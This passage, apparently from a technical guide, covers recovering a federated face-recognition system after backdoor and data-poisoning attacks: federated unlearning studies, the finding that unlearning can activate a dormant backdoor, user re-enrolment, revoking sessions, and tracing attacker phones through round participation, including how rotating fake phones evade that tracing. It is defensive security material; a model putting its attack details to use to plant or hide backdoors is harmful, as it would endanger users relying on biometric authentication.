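*Federated unlearning* tries to remove a client's influence with less work than full retraining. *FedUP* (2025) tests this with 5, 10 or 20 clients after backdoor attacks and attacks that give pictures false labels, and compares the results with a model retrained without the malicious data. *f-FUM* (2026) removes one client out of 5 or 10, with 66% or 80% of the data corrupted, from networks that classify small pictures of digits, clothing and objects. It also tests removing 2% of each client's data, which is closer to an honest owner having a few false pictures.

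*Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) tests its method on a backdoor that makes a digit recogniser classify any marked digit as a 9. A successful repair must stop the false 9s and restore the correct digits. A face extractor outputs embeddings rather than labels from a fixed list, so the developer would check that the trigger no longer makes strangers' embeddings similar and that genuine users still match.

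These experiments differ too much from a system with thousands of single-owner phones to show that unlearning would remove a backdoor there. Retraining is therefore safer when the honest phones are still available.

Unlearning can also help an attacker. *BadFU* (2025) found that removing data can activate a backdoor that had little effect before. A server shouldn't release an unlearned model automatically after a deletion request. The developer should repeat the attack tests before releasing any unlearned or retrained model.

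### Re-enrolling users

Users need to enrol again if their enrolment is false or if their templates may have changed under the poisoned extractor. Other users can keep their enrolments, although their phones may have to recompute the templates. Asking everyone to enrol again would give attackers many new opportunities at once.

The app should first confirm the person's identity without relying on the old template. It should then delete that template and any false pictures. The new capture has to pass all the enrolment checks, and the phone should process it with the restored extractor.

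Deleting the template doesn't cancel access it has already granted. On phones with Class 3 biometrics, Android requires a new authenticator ID after re-enrolment, so software can detect the change. It also requires phones with biometrics of any class to let users remove individual enrolments. An app with its own recogniser needs similar functions, and should cancel any login sessions, payment approvals and keys that relied on the false template.

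### Records to keep

| Record | Use in recovery | Effect of secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Saved extractors | Rolling back and finding when an attack began | None |
| Phones that took part in each round | Finding every round that a suspect joined | None, if the server keeps the list |
| Each phone's update and weight | Rebuilding a round without a suspect, and some kinds of unlearning | The server has only the total |
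| Attestation and enrolment check results | Finding related phones | None |
| Extractor version and update dates for each template | Deciding who has to enrol again | None |
| Release tests and thresholds | Checking the restored version | None |

Privacy is a bigger difficulty than storage. With a 4-megabyte extractor, 200 saved versions take 800 megabytes, and the updates from 100 phones in each of 200 rounds take 80 gigabytes. The updates are much more sensitive than the saved versions, so the server should encrypt them, keep the key separately and delete them after a fixed period. If the server deletes them after 30 days and an attack takes 60 days to discover, it can still roll back and retrain, but it cannot rebuild the rounds from when the attack began.

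Secure aggregation prevents the server from recomputing a round with one phone's update left out, but the list of participants may still identify an attacker. Suppose tests on the saved extractors show that a backdoor became stronger in five rounds. If each round includes 100 of 1,000 phones, an honest phone has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of having taken part in all five, so a phone that did is a strong suspect. With only three such rounds, about one honest phone would also fit the pattern by chance.

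This method requires a saved extractor from every round and a known trigger, and it fails if several fake phones take turns. A server that aggregates updates in small groups and saves each group's total can also rebuild a round without the suspect's group.
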